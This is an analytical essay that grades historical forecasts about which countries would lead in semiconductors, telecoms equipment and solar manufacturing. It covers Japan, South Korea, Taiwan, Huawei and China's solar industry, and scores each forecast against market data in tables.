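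The prediction was badly wrong if judged by sales. Compaq, an American firm, became the largest seller of personal computers in the year the United States was supposed to lose its lead, and most personal computers had American processors. But the prediction came true almost to the month if the lead is judged by the single fastest computer, since Japanese supercomputers topped six of the seven half-yearly world rankings from November 1993 to November 1996. Sematech's staff were probably not thinking of one government laboratory's machine, so it is fairer to count the forecast mainly as a failure. Still, the graph could reasonably be defended, because best performance is the default measure for a forecast that says only "lead".

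### Why the American industry recovered

Langlois and Steinmueller give three reasons for the recovery. The first is that American firms learned from Japan, as the pessimists had recommended. American factories adopted Japanese quality control, and the share of their chips that were usable rose from 60% in 1986 to 84% in 1991. Japanese factories went from 75% to 93% over the same years, so the gap narrowed from 15 percentage points to nine. The improvement helped, but it still left the Americans behind, so it can't by itself explain why they regained the lead.

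The second was the separation of chip design from manufacturing. Better design software and more standard manufacturing allowed a firm to design a chip and pay another firm to make it, so small American companies could specialise in design without raising the money for a factory. The fragmentation that had worried the MIT commission became useful, because many independent firms could try different ideas at once.

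The third and most important was a change in which chips mattered. After losing the memory market, Intel and others concentrated on microprocessors and other products where design matters more than manufacturing cost, just as personal computers were spreading. Computers accounted for 40% of the integrated circuits sold on the open market in 1989 and 50% in 1996. By then American companies made 72% of the world's microprocessors and related chips, with Intel alone making 43%, while Japanese companies made 21%. In 1998 Intel's revenue of $22.7 billion exceeded the combined revenue of the next three chipmakers.

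Many pessimists had also believed that a country without a DRAM industry would fall behind in all chips, because firms learned the newest manufacturing methods by making memory in bulk. But American companies found they could learn CMOS well enough by making logic chips and specialised memory. They needed large volume, which demand for personal computers provided.

The takeover forecasts were right about DRAM but wrong that the rest of the industry would follow. It is less clear whether a careful forecaster in 1989 should have known better. Intel was already strong in personal computers, and microprocessors clearly earned more than memory chips. But Langlois and Steinmueller think luck mattered at least as much as strategy, which suggests that the recovery was far from certain. They also have a stake in the argument, because the one dissent from the time that they cite is a 1988 book whose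 lead author was Langlois.

The warnings may also have helped to prevent what they predicted. Fear of Japan led to Sematech and the 1986 trade agreement that restrained Japanese chip pricing. If most of the recovery came from microprocessors, this effect was probably modest, but nobody can know what would have happened without the warnings.

### Doubts about Samsung

In February 1983 Lee Byung-chul, the founder of Samsung, decided to invest heavily in memory chips. South Korea's chip industry then consisted almost entirely of assembly for foreign firms. Park's *What Are the "Tokyo Declaration" and the "New Management Declaration"?* reports that critics said the business would fail within three years, and that a company which could not yet make a decent television should not attempt cutting-edge technology. Many believed that only countries with more than 100 million people and an income above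 $10,000 per person could sustain a chip industry.

South Korea had 40 million people and an income of about $2,000 per person. The rule seems to describe the two countries that then dominated the industry, the United States and Japan. Japan had about 120 million people and just about reached the income threshold. Philips, one of the world's larger chipmakers, was already a counterexample in 1983, because its home country, the Netherlands, had only 14 million people. Under the rule, a chipmaker also needed a big home market, but South Korea exported about 90% of the chips it made in 1989.

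These doubts can't be scored because they come from a newspaper retrospective written forty years later and none is attributed to a named person. Companies also have an incentive to include doubters in their histories, because doubters make the founder look bolder. It is also unclear who the doubters were. Fox Business' *How Samsung Got Into the Chip Business* cites an unnamed source for the claim that Lee Byung-chul himself was among the initial sceptics when his son wanted to buy into a struggling chip firm in 1974.

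Specialists at the time were much less dismissive. Dataquest's *Korean Semiconductor Industry Analysis* (1986) noted that the business press was already presenting South Korea as a threat to the market leaders. Korean firms had entered when the market peaked in 1984 and lost huge sums in 1985. Dataquest wrote that they had the expertise, licences and staff "but no market," yet it expected them to design, make and sell their own products in the West during the next business cycle.

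Chip cycles usually last four or five years, so that forecast ran to about 1990, and it held. *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry* (Kim, 1996) gives Samsung's share of the world memory market as virtually nothing in 1984, 1.4% in 1986 and 5.6% in 1988. The forecast fitted Samsung better than its rivals. Hyundai first chose a different kind of memory, could not make it reliably, and spent 1986 to 1991 producing chips for Texas Instruments.

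Samsung's lag behind the leaders shrank with nearly every generation:

| Generation | Korean lag in development |
|---|---|
| 64K | about four years |
| 256K | about two years |
| 1M | about one year |
| 4M | six months to a year |
| 16M | roughly level |
| 64M | first in the world |

Park's figure for the 64K lag fits the dates, since the Japanese and Americans had the chip in 1979 and Samsung had it in late 1983. The figures for 256K and 1M come from a blog post, *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009), which would be weak evidence alone, but they also fit the dates each generation appeared. For 4M, the same post gives a lag of six months, while *Jump to becoming the World's Greatest Semiconductor Superpower*, from ETRI, the state institute that coordinated the work, gives a year. The ETRI account also claims that South Korea made the first 64M chip, which it dates to 1992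 in its timeline and 1993 in its text. All these dates are for working samples. Sales came later, and Samsung became the largest DRAM producer in 1992.

The early lags make Samsung look somewhat more capable than it was, because it licensed its 64K and 256K designs from Micron, which needed the money. By Kim's account, the 1M chip was the first that Samsung designed itself. The lag kept falling after Samsung stopped using licensed designs, which is stronger evidence of its ability than the earlier jump to four years.

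Someone who knew only the first three lags in 1986, each half the one before, could have extrapolated to six months at 4M and three months at 16M, which is close to what happened. But halving a lag never turns it into a lead, so this method would have missed Samsung's lead at 64M. Samsung got ahead by repeating the Japanese strategy of developing two generations together, 4M and 16M, and by moving faster from sample to mass production. Shin says that step took the established firms three years with the 16M chip and took Samsung two.

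South Korea's success, like Japan's, was partly luck. Kim dates the Korean breakthrough to 1987 and attributes it mainly to the trade dispute between the United States and Japan, which kept memory prices high just as Samsung had new factories to fill. A sceptic in 1983 could not have known about the dispute, and without it the prediction "fail within three years" might have been nearly right.

By the mid-1990s, forecasts about South Korea were mostly extrapolations, and they held up well. Kim quotes a July 1995 projection from the newspaper *Seoul Kyungje* that Korean firms would have 39% of the DRAM market by 1998 and Japanese firms 37%. *The Korean Semiconductor Industry* (Mushkudiani, 2000) puts the two countries level in 1996, at around 40% each, and ETRI says South Korea has led since 1998.

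Kim's own forecast was more cautious. Memory made up 84.7% of Korean chip production in 1993 but only 27.5% of world chip demand, and Kim doubted that South Korea's system of large conglomerates and weak suppliers would do well in other kinds of chip, or even in memory as competition changed. Ten years later, Korean firms were still minor producers of processors and logic chips, as Kim had expected. But Kim was wrong about memory, where South Korea briefly lost first place when Hynix, the successor to Hyundai's chip business, ran into a financial crisis, then regained it in 2002.

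### Taiwan and the foundry

In 1986, Dataquest described the Korean firms as struggling, and cited as one sign that they were being "forced" to become foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. People in the industry apparently saw such work as something to fall back on when a firm could not sell its own products.

A year later, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) opened solely as a foundry, making chips that other companies designed. Its founder, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments. The Taiwanese government put up about half the money and Philips a little over a quarter. Chang later said that Intel and Texas Instruments both declined to invest. Refusing was reasonable because TSMC's manufacturing technology was about two generations old and hardly any of its intended customers, companies that designed chips without owning a factory,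 existed yet.

Turning down an investment shows what somebody thought, but it doesn't specify an outcome or a date, so it isn't graded here. Jerry Sanders, the head of the American chipmaker AMD, liked to repeat that "real men have fabs" (fabrication plants), and that isn't graded for the same reason. AMD gave up its own factories in 2009, and TSMC now makes its main processors.

The foundry also made it less clear what a forecast of leadership means. Up to the 1980s one company normally designed, manufactured and sold a chip, so a country that led in one of these usually led in the others. After these tasks were split between companies, American firms could lead in design while depending on Taiwan for production. Shin, writing in 2015, thought design houses and foundries shared leadership in chips made this way, and that it was hard to argue leadership had changed hands at all. By about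 2018 TSMC was producing chips on a newer process node (the industry's label for a generation of manufacturing) than Intel could. Someone who forecast in 1987 that Taiwan would never lead in chips would today be wrong about manufacturing but right about design. The same distinction applies to forecasts about mainland China's chips.

The Sematech and MIT entries below rest on later descriptions, and the second is a reading of what the commission implied.

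| Forecast | Date | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan passes the US in chip sales (Shimura) | 1980 | Happened in about 1986 | Held |
| Silicon Valley collapses (Shimura) | 1980 | Record number of start-ups in the mid-1980s | Failed |
| Reasoning, conversing computers within ten years (Fifth Generation project) | 1982 | Parallel machines with few users | Failed (official target) |
| Japan leads computing unless the US responds (Feigenbaum and McCorduck) | 1983 | The US responded | Untestable |
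| Korean firms sell their own chips in the West within a business cycle (Dataquest) | 1986 | Samsung had 5.6% of world memory sales by 1988 | Held |
| A fragmented US chip industry keeps losing (MIT commission) | 1989 | US regained the lead in about 1993 | Failed |
| US loses its lead in computers around 1994 (Sematech graph) | by 1992 | US led in sales; Japan had the fastest supercomputer | Failed by sales, held by top speed |
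| South Korea passes Japan in DRAM by 1998 (*Seoul Kyungje*) | 1995 | Happened by 1998 | Held |
| South Korea struggles outside memory (Kim) | 1996 | Still a minor producer in 2006 | Held |
| South Korea struggles in memory (Kim) | 1996 | Still the largest producer in 2006 | Failed |

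## Was China expected to lead in telecoms equipment?

Companies such as Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei sell the equipment that phone and internet operators use, including radios on masts, the computers at the core of mobile networks, fibre-optic links between cities and the routers that direct internet traffic. They agree on a technical standard for each generation of mobile service so that phones work on any maker's network. A patent is "essential" if nobody can follow the standard without using the invention it covers. Its owner can charge rivals to use it or let them use it in exchange for the use of their patents, so a company with few essential patents pays more to compete.

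China's two main suppliers are ZTE, a state-owned company founded in 1985, and Huawei, a private company founded in 1987. Smith-Gillespie (2001) interviewed managers at both for his MIT thesis, *Building China's High-Tech Telecom Equipment Industry*. Foreign manufacturers still dominated the Chinese market at the time, but he found that both companies were already close behind the technological frontier, mainly through their own research. Network equipment also suited followers because they could buy first-rate components from specialist suppliers and concentrate on combining them.

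### The low-cost copier

Journalists were often less impressed. *Unplugging the Chinese hi-tech myth*, a South China Morning Post column from the early 2000s, dismissed Chinese attempts to reverse-engineer sophisticated technology, with Huawei as the one notable exception. *The struggle of the champions*, published in The Economist in January 2005, did not make that exception. It argued that China could not readily build globally competitive companies without far-reaching political reform. Officials could change the rules overnight and favour well-connected firms, so managers went for quick profits and neglected long-term research.

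The Economist had some evidence that Huawei was weak. Many of its contracts for third-generation (3G) mobile networks were in minor markets, and it had about 80 support staff in France, where Alcatel had thousands. But Huawei expected to earn two-fifths of its 2004 revenue abroad. A manager at the French operator Neuf Telecom also told the magazine that Huawei's technology was better than Western rivals' and 30% cheaper.

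Two months later The Economist reported on a survey of more than 100 operators, in an article reproduced in *Huawei rising* (2005). Huawei ranked eighth among suppliers of fixed-line equipment, up from 18th a year earlier. Jean-Charles Doineau of the consultancy Ovum said Western suppliers should be "very scared". In April BT, Britain's largest operator, chose Huawei as a supplier for its new national network.

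Huawei expanded beyond poor countries, although the sceptics had expected its low prices to confine it there. It paid senior engineers a quarter of the going rate in rich countries, and the Chinese suppliers offered discounts of up to 50%. The Economist's *Up, up and Huawei* (2009) describes how Huawei and ZTE started in Asia and Africa, where Western suppliers charged too much and took little interest, and then moved on to richer customers. Arriving late also saved work, because Nokia and Ericsson had already spent years developing GSM, the main second-generation standard. ZTE built its first GSM base station in six months.

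By 2009 they were improving on what they had copied. Both sold base stations that could run several generations of mobile service at once, and América Móvil, Latin America's largest operator, found that Huawei's halved its stations' power use. Huawei was supplying Vodafone, Telefónica and T-Mobile as well as BT. The Economist's 2005 forecast therefore failed for telecoms in less than five years, even though the political reform the magazine had thought necessary had not happened. But the forecast was about Chinese companies in general, and success in telecoms is little evidence of how the others would do.

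### Cisco's lawsuit

Much of Huawei's reputation for copying came from a January 2003 lawsuit by Cisco, the American company that dominated internet routers. According to Converge Digest, Cisco alleged that Huawei's software contained text, file names and even bugs identical to those in Cisco's own. In June, a Texas court temporarily barred Huawei from selling products with the disputed code. The companies suspended the case that autumn while Huawei changed its products. In CRN's *Cisco Halts Huawei Suit, Brings Settlement Closer*, a lawyer for 3Com, Huawei's American partner, said the agreement involved no admission of guilt.

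Cisco dropped its suit against Huawei in July 2004, after an independent expert reviewed Huawei's revisions. CIOL's *Cisco forgives Huawei* reports that Huawei had changed its manuals, help screens and command interface and removed some of the disputed code. The dismissal prevented Cisco from suing again over the same facts. The Economist's statement that Cisco "successfully sued" goes too far, because no court ruled on the copying.

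But Huawei had copied some of Cisco's code. In 2012, after a Huawei executive claimed that the review had found no infringement, Cisco published extracts from the expert's report. The expert concluded that Huawei had electronically copied one Cisco routine, including the programmers' comments and spacing, and had used two of Cisco's library files. Cisco chose the extracts, but it is hard to see what context would make this copying innocent.

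The copied routine compares two pieces of text. Any competent programmer could write such a routine, so copying it suggests that Huawei cut corners more than that it lacked ability. Cisco also said that Huawei had admitted using code for one of Cisco's proprietary routing protocols, which is better evidence that Huawei depended on Cisco's technology. A reader in 2004 could reasonably have concluded that Huawei was behind in routers, but not that it was behind in radio or optical equipment, where it soon did well. CIOL reported that analysts expected low-cost rivals to put pressure on Cisco eventually, but Cisco's sales more than doubled over the next decade. The older telecoms suppliers came under pressure instead, and Canada's Nortel went bankrupt in 2009.

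### China's own 3G standard

The doubters' forecasts were more accurate for TD-SCDMA, the 3G standard that Chinese officials began promoting in the late 1990s. Whalley, Zhou and An (2009) explain in *Chinese Experience with Global 3G Standard-Setting* that China wanted to rely less on foreign technology with high licence fees. The government planned to create enough demand to establish the standard by requiring it at home, and then to offer it to operators abroad.

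TD-SCDMA took much longer to develop than expected. The government held back all 3G licences until January 2009 so that at least one network would use the standard, then required China Mobile, the world's largest operator by subscribers, to adopt it. Manufacturers had to completely redesign their phones for it, so few models were available. China Mobile hoped for 10 million TD-SCDMA subscribers by the end of 2009 and had 959,000 by the end of June, about half of whom used the network only to connect laptops.

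The Economist wrote that September that any prospect of foreign operators adopting TD-SCDMA, China's homegrown 3G standard, had disappeared, and no large foreign operator ever did adopt it. At home, China Mobile had more than 190 million 3G customers by the end of 2013, but they had few other reasons to want the technology.

China Mobile and its suppliers then promoted TD-LTE, a version of the fourth-generation (4G) standard, as the successor to TD-SCDMA. Mike Thelander, an analyst at Signals Research, dismissed this as face-saving because the two technologies were incompatible. TD-LTE did spread to other countries, including India and Japan. Like TD-SCDMA, it sends and receives in turn on a single frequency, a method that most fifth-generation (5G) networks now use, so the TD-SCDMA project may have taught Chinese engineers something useful. Still, Datang, the state-owned company that led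 the project, did far less well abroad than Huawei, which did only the minimum to support TD-SCDMA.

### From fourth place to first

Huawei was the world's fourth-largest maker of network equipment in 2008. In 2009, Thelander thought that only Ericsson and Huawei were sure to survive the next ten years. Both did, but so did Nokia and ZTE. The Economist's *Who's afraid of Huawei?* (2012) reported that Huawei had just overtaken Ericsson, though the comparison seems to have included Huawei's phones.

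By then the industry was starting to think about 5G, and Huawei helped to write the standard. In 2016 the standards body 3GPP chose error-correction methods for 5G. It picked polar codes, which Huawei had championed, for the control signals, and codes backed by the American firm Qualcomm and others for the data. A Turkish engineer, Erdal Arıkan, had invented polar codes, and Huawei developed them further.

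By most counts, Huawei has declared more patents essential to 5G and submitted more technical proposals than any other company. Both measures favour companies that file a lot, because companies declare their own patents essential and rejected proposals count as much as accepted ones. TelecomTV's *Huawei releases 2025 Annual Report* puts the company's research spending for 2025 at CNY192.3 billion (about $27.5 billion), or 21.8% of revenue, although this includes research on phones, chips and cars.

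The market research firm Dell'Oro estimates each supplier's share of world revenue from network equipment. The figures below come from its estimates as reported by Converge Digest, IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’ Oro* (2021), and TelecomLead's *Huawei strengthens lead in global telecom equipment market* and *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market*.

| Year | Huawei | Nokia | Ericsson | ZTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
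| 2018 | 28% | 17% | 14% | 8% |
| 2019 | 28% | 16% | 14% | 9% |
| 2020 | 31% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| 2023 | 30% | 15% | 12% | 11% |
| 2024 | 31% | 14% | 13% | 11% |
| First half of 2025 | 31% | 13% | 12% | 10% |

Huawei still led in the first half of 2026 and was gaining share outside China, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* (2026).

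### Would American sanctions finish Huawei?

In May 2019 the US government stopped American companies from supplying Huawei without a licence. In 2020 it extended the ban to chips that foreign factories made with American tools, and some analysts called this a death sentence. Their reasoning implied that Huawei could keep building products only until its stock of chips ran out. If the stock lasted two years, the company should have collapsed by about the end of 2022.

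That was close to the truth for phones. Huawei sold about 240 million in 2019 but roughly 35 million in 2021, after it lost access to advanced chips and Google's apps and sold its cheaper Honor brand. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst known for his forecasts about phone makers, said in 2020 that Huawei would at best lose market share and at worst leave the market. He was right, but his forecast covered such a wide range of outcomes that it was likely to be. Chips made in China later helped Huawei's sales recover. Annual sales had reached over 45 million by 2024, according to Fidelity's *After years of survival, China's Huawei returns to revenue peak*, which was still less than a fifth of the 2019 total.

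The forecast of collapse was wrong for networks. Network equipment depends less on the newest chips than phones do, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Omdia on resurgence of Huawei*. In 2024 Huawei was the largest supplier of mobile radio equipment in Asia and Oceania, in Latin America, and in the Middle East and Africa, and the third-largest in Europe. North America was the only region where it was not in the top three. It also passed Nokia that year to become the largest network supplier outside China, according to estimates in Signal Integrity Journal.

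In June 2019 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, forecast overall revenue of about $100 billion for both 2019 and 2020, with a revival in 2021. The company actually took in about $123 billion and $137 billion. Revenue then fell by 29% in 2021 to CNY636.8 billion (*2021 Annual Report*), or about $100 billion. This was almost exactly the low point Ren had forecast, but it came in the year he had expected a revival. By 2025 revenue had recovered to CNY880.9 billion, about 1% below the 2020 record, partly thanks to a new business supplying carmakers.

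The sanctions were still costly. Huawei's revenue had grown by 19% in 2019 but was no larger in 2025 than in 2020, so a forecast that the sanctions would stop the company growing for five years would have been right.

### Did China come to dominate 5G?

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that China was on track to "repeat in 5G what happened with the United States in 4G". American operators had built 4G networks early, and American phones and apps had then spread around the world. In *The Great Tech Rivalry* (2021), Allison, Klyman and colleagues quoted the warning and thought China's early start would help it develop services that run on 5G.

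China did build its network early. In 2021, Allison and his co-authors judged American 5G infrastructure to be years behind. But 5G has not spread a group of Chinese services abroad the way 4G spread American apps. Under the ten-year rule, this part of the forecast has until 2029, so it is too early to grade. There may be few new services to dominate, because they need the full version of 5G, which most operators have yet to offer widely.

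Huawei and ZTE don't dominate equipment sales worldwide either. They had 41% of the world market between them in the first half of 2025, but only 25% of the market outside China, compared with 33% for Nokia and Ericsson together.

### State support or merit?

Many critics attribute Huawei's success to the Chinese state. *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, attributes China's gains in telecoms equipment and similar industries mostly to subsidies and a large, often protected home market. Designing a base station costs the same whether a company sells a hundred or a hundred thousand, so guaranteed sales at home spread that cost over more units and let the company charge less abroad. Huawei also received tens of billions in loans from state banks, according to Majalla's *China’s Long March to Technological Supremacy*.

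By a rough calculation from Dell'Oro's figures, Huawei earns about half of its network revenue in China. It had about 31% of the world market in 2025 and, by the estimate in Signal Integrity Journal, 41% outside North America. Since it sells almost nothing in North America, that region must be about a quarter of the market. North America and China together make up slightly more than half, so China is a little over a quarter. Huawei has 21% of the market outside China, so about half of its revenue comes from there. Its share of the countries outside both China and North America is about 31%, the same as its world share.

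Huawei does not depend on captive customers for its lead, although profits from them may help pay for its foreign sales. Protection alone doesn't explain that lead, because ZTE has the same home market, and state ownership as well, but only 4% of sales outside China. This fits Kennedy's argument that private firms should do better than state champions at the frontier, though ZTE has hardly stalled, with a tenth of the world market.

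Direct evidence also shows that the equipment is good. Huawei brought a more efficient type of radio amplifier to market before Ericsson and Nokia, and large European operators that could easily have borrowed elsewhere bought its products. Telefónica told an American official in 2020 that its networks in Brazil and Germany would soon be free of Huawei, but it was still a big customer in both countries in 2025. Telefónica's continued use of Huawei is weaker evidence than the original purchases, because replacing a working network is expensive.

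It is much harder to know whether Huawei could have paid for its research without state-backed loans and sales, because no comparable Chinese supplier grew without such support. If state money paid for better engineering, both support and merit help explain Huawei's success. But the forecasters who expected Huawei to keep making cheap copies knew about the state's help, and some thought it would hold the company back.

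In the table, Doineau's remark is interpreted as a forecast that Western suppliers would lose heavily to Huawei. The collapse forecast was a common view at the time rather than one person's prediction.

| Forecast | Date | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-SCDMA wins customers abroad (Chinese government) | late 1990s | No large foreign operator adopted it | Failed (official target) |
| No globally competitive companies without political reform (The Economist) | 2005 | Huawei supplied Europe's biggest operators by 2009 | Failed for telecoms |
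| Western suppliers should be "very scared" (Doineau) | 2005 | Nortel went bankrupt; Huawei became the largest supplier | Held |
| TD-SCDMA will not spread abroad (The Economist) | 2009 | It did not | Held |
| Ericsson and Huawei sure to last a decade (Thelander) | 2009 | Both did | Held |
| Huawei's revenue about $100 billion in 2019 and 2020 (Ren) | 2019 | About $123 billion and $137 billion | Failed |
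| China repeats America's 4G success in 5G (Defense Innovation Board) | 2019 | Early national network; no comparable spread of services yet | Held for networks, untestable for services |
| Huawei loses phone sales or leaves the market (Kuo) | 2020 | Sales fell by about 85% from 2019 to 2021 | Held |
| Sanctions finish Huawei | 2020 | Phones shrank drastically; networks kept their lead; revenue recovered | Failed, narrowly for phones |

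## Did forecasters expect China to lead in solar technology?

Huawei and ZTE caught up in telecoms mainly through their own research. Chinese solar companies did little research at first and bought machines that foreign suppliers had developed, so they looked much more like the imitators that sceptics described.

Making a solar panel takes four steps. A chemical plant purifies silicon into polysilicon, which is more than 99.999% pure. A second factory melts the polysilicon into ingots and saws them into thin wafers. A third turns each wafer into a cell, which produces a current when light hits it. A fourth solders cells together and seals them behind glass to make the finished panel, called a module.

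Around 2005, companies in rich countries led every step of production. Sharp of Japan was the largest cell maker, and China made about 7% of the world's cells. De la Tour, Glachant and Ménière (2010) found in *Innovation and international technology transfer* that by 2007 China had a large share of the last two steps but very little of the first two. They also found that the United States, Germany and Japan made over 80% of the polysilicon.

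| Step | China's share of output, 2007 | Share of the whole chain's profit | Suppliers of complete production lines, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 2.5% | 41% | not counted |
| Ingots and wafers | under 5% | 41% | 1 for ingots, 9 for wafers |
| Cells | 27% (with modules) | 11% | 15 |
| Modules | 27% (with cells) | 7% | 26 |

China had entered the steps of solar manufacturing where it could buy a complete factory line and run it without much experience. Competition in those steps was fierce because they were easy to enter, and profits were thin.

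### Would China remain an assembler?

The three French economists made a good case that China's success was shallow. Suntech, the largest Chinese producer, spent 0.8% of its 2008 sales on research and Trina spent 0.4%, while Germany's Q-Cells spent 2%. Chinese inventors filed 37% of the world's patents on silicon purification in 2006–07, but they sought protection abroad for only 1% of their solar patents, compared with 15% for German inventors and 26% for Japanese ones. Companies patented minor inventions mainly to impress the officials who awarded subsidies.

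But de la Tour and colleagues did not forecast a limit to China's progress. They warned that patents might miss improvements that engineers made on the production line and kept secret. They also thought it was "too early to predict a success" in China's attempt to enter the polysilicon industry.

Published forecasts that Chinese solar firms would remain assemblers are hard to find. Zhang and Gallagher (2016), in *Innovation and technology transfer through global value chains*, write that China's success "surprised many observers", which suggests that the expectation was common even if few people published it. Broader forecasts that China would hit a limit in innovation came late. When Gupta and Wang argued in November 2013 that China could not be a global innovation leader, the country already made about 60% of the world's solar cells.

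### The bet on thin film

The forecasts with dates and numbers were about thin-film panels, a rival to silicon panels. Manufacturers make them without wafers, by depositing layers a few micrometres thick on a backing such as glass. Thin-film panels convert less of the light into electricity than silicon panels but used to cost much less to make. American companies led in thin film and China's factories mostly made silicon panels, so a forecast that thin film would win implied that China had chosen the wrong technology.

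The market research firm iSuppli expected thin film's market share to grow from 14% in 2008 to 31% by 2013, according to *Market Share of Thin-film PV Panels Expected to Double by 2013* (Lucy, 2009). The consultancy GTM Research forecast 30% for 2013 in a May 2010 announcement (Greentech Media, *GTM Research*). *Thin-Film Photovoltaic (PV) Cells Market Analysis to 2020* (Aster, 2010) reported a GBI Research forecast of 38% by 2020.

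Thin film's actual share in 2013 was about 10%, based on production figures from the renewable energy network REN21. It was under 5% by 2020, and thin film now accounts for about 2% of the world's panel-making capacity.

The forecasters had some good evidence. The American company First Solar made thin-film panels for less than 90 cents a watt, about half what silicon panels cost, and became the world's largest panel maker in 2009. Inside Climate News' *Move Over, Silicon* (2009) argued that First Solar's growth should end talk of a Chinese advantage. The article also mentions unnamed analysts who correctly expected First Solar to lose its dominance. The Chinese company Suntech was the largest producer by 2011.

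Part of thin film's advantage was temporary. In 2007–08 the price of polysilicon rose by about 900% within months, which made silicon panels expensive. The high price also led companies to build new polysilicon plants, and when these opened during a recession, the price collapsed. In *Despite multiple challenges, the maturing thin-film PV sector looks set to increase*, Mehta noted that the price of Asian silicon modules had fallen from about $3.50 a watt to $2.25 in nine months, but still expected thin film to gain market share.

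GTM Research, where Mehta worked, even predicted the glut of panels and the price war that followed. But it expected prices to fall only to about $1.20 a watt by 2013, and they were already below that by the end of 2011. It also expected Germany to remain the largest national market through 2013, but by then China was buying more panels than any other country. Richard Swanson, the founder of SunPower, an American maker of silicon panels, judged better when he warned in 2009 that competition from silicon would "remain formidable", though he had an interest in saying so.

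### How the know-how reached China

Chinese companies learned to make good solar cells quickly because much of the know-how was built into machines they could buy. If know-how can't be read from a patent, as Gilli and Gilli argue, learning without those machines should have taken far longer.

In the mid-2000s, German equipment makers worked closely with German solar cell makers to develop specialized machines. They then sold the machines to China and trained the buyers' engineers. Large customers suggested improvements, which the suppliers could include in the machines they sold to everyone else. According to Hart (2020), in *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation*, a German expert commission concluded in 2012 that these exports had been the main source of Chinese companies' know-how. Chinese companies later learned to build the equipment themselves and undercut the German suppliers.

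Knowledge also spread through people who had studied or worked abroad, and through employees who moved between companies. Suntech's founder had studied at the University of New South Wales in Australia, where the solar researcher Martin Green had his laboratory, and had worked for an Australian solar company. At the three largest Chinese producers, 61% of board members had studied or worked abroad. Within China, skilled employees changed jobs so often that the nine biggest solar companies agreed not to hire them from each other. Licences hardly mattered, and de la Tour and colleagues knew of only one.

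Companies learned the rest by running the production lines. Nahm and Steinfeld (2014), in *Scale-up Nation*, conducted more than 100 interviews at 42 Chinese wind and solar firms between 2010 and 2013. They argued that these firms had developed unique abilities in bringing technology to market and in innovation related to manufacturing, such as redesigning a product so that a factory could make it faster and more cheaply. Little of this work appears in patent counts, which is partly why Nahm and Steinfeld viewed Chinese innovation more favourably than the French team did.

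Polysilicon was harder because the leading companies kept secret how they controlled the reactions cheaply, though the basic chemistry had been public for decades. This secrecy delayed China by only a few years. The Chinese government paid for research, and the price spike brought in private money. Chinese producers planned to make 15% of the world's polysilicon in 2010 and exceeded that. By 2021, China had roughly four-fifths of the world's capacity. It now has about 85% of capacity across the solar supply chain and 95% for wafers, according to International Energy Agency figures in pv magazine Australia's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026).

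### How volume lowers cost

Solar panels, like batteries, follow a learning curve. Each time the total number ever made doubles, the price falls by roughly the same percentage, called the learning rate. Prices fall because manufacturers waste less material, build bigger factories and use cheaper, faster machines. The equipment and buildings needed for a given amount of output cost 85% less in 2018 than in 2007.

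PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026), on an annual industry roadmap, gives a learning rate of 26% for 1976 to 2025, meaning that prices fell by about 26% with each doubling of cumulative capacity. IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (2025) reports that the world had about 15 gigawatts of panels at the end of 2008 and 2,261 gigawatts at the end of 2024, which is about 150 times as much, or 7.2 doublings. At a 26% learning rate, a module that cost $3.50 a watt in late 2008 would have cost 3.50 × 0.74^7.2, or about $0.40 a watt, at the end of 2024.

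The real price was about $0.08. The polysilicon shortage had raised the starting price, and by 2024 a glut was forcing companies to sell at very low prices, so the fall overstates how much manufacturers learned. But the ordinary learning rate alone accounts for a fall of almost 90%.

A learning curve doesn't determine which country benefits, because anyone can buy a better machine. But China's factories, equipment makers and suppliers were close together, and some of what they learned seems to have stayed there. Analysts at an American government laboratory estimated that the lowest profitable price for an American-made module was 20% above that of a Chinese one in 2012 and 32% above it in 2018, even though labour had become a smaller part of production.

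State support also contributed. A team from MIT and the same laboratory attributed only a sixth of the price gap in 2012 to subsidies and the rest to scale and suppliers. Hart calls this distinction meaningless, because Chinese companies could not have reached that scale without state-directed credit and a protected home market. Suntech alone received $3.7 billion in cheap loans from local state banks between 2005 and 2012. Hart's objection seems right, although it can't explain why so many subsidised firms failed, including Suntech in 2013.

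### Record-breaking cells

A solar cell's efficiency is the share of light energy it turns into electricity. By 2020, Chinese firms had only begun to appear among the record holders for silicon cells. In November 2022, China's LONGi reached 26.81%, just above the 26.7% record that Japan's Kaneka had set in 2017. A German institute certified the result, and PV Tech's *LONGi sets new world record efficiency for silicon solar cells* reports that Martin Green confirmed it as the highest for any silicon cell. LONGi used a full-size wafer suitable for mass production, which fits Nahm and Steinfeld's view that manufacturing experience can produce new technology.

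LONGi raised the record to 27.3% in 2024. In April 2026, it announced 28.13% (LONGi, 2026), which is slightly higher than the whole cell's efficiency because the testers shaded its less efficient edges. The best result without shading is 27.8%, also by LONGi, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026).

The company also leads in tandem cells, which put a layer of perovskite, a cheap crystalline material, on top of silicon so that each absorbs a different part of the light. Its record efficiency rose from 33.9% in November 2023 to 35.5% in July 2026. The theoretical limit for a cell with a single light-absorbing material is 33.7%. However, Germany's Fraunhofer Institute and its partners made the most efficient module, which uses much more expensive materials.

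Judged by best performance, Gupta and Wang's forecast therefore held in solar for nine of its ten years and failed in the last. These records do not contradict Wadhwa's forecast that China would not create new industries. American scientists made the first silicon solar cell in 1954, Japanese scientists made the first perovskite one in 2009, and Fraunhofer developed the design that most factories now use.

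### Did China's rise slow innovation down?

Hart accepts that Chinese companies made panels cheaper and better, but argues that the world lost alternatives because subsidised competition drove out companies with more original ideas. Of 34 thin-film start-ups in one study, 27 had left the business by 2015. SunPower and First Solar spent about 5% of revenue on research, while their Chinese rivals spent 1 to 2%. The number of inventions important enough to patent in the United States, Europe and Japan peaked in 2010 and then fell steeply. Such patents by Japanese and German inventors dropped by more than 90% in less than five years. Chinese inventors, who accounted for less than 4% of the total from 2001 to 2015, did not make up the difference.

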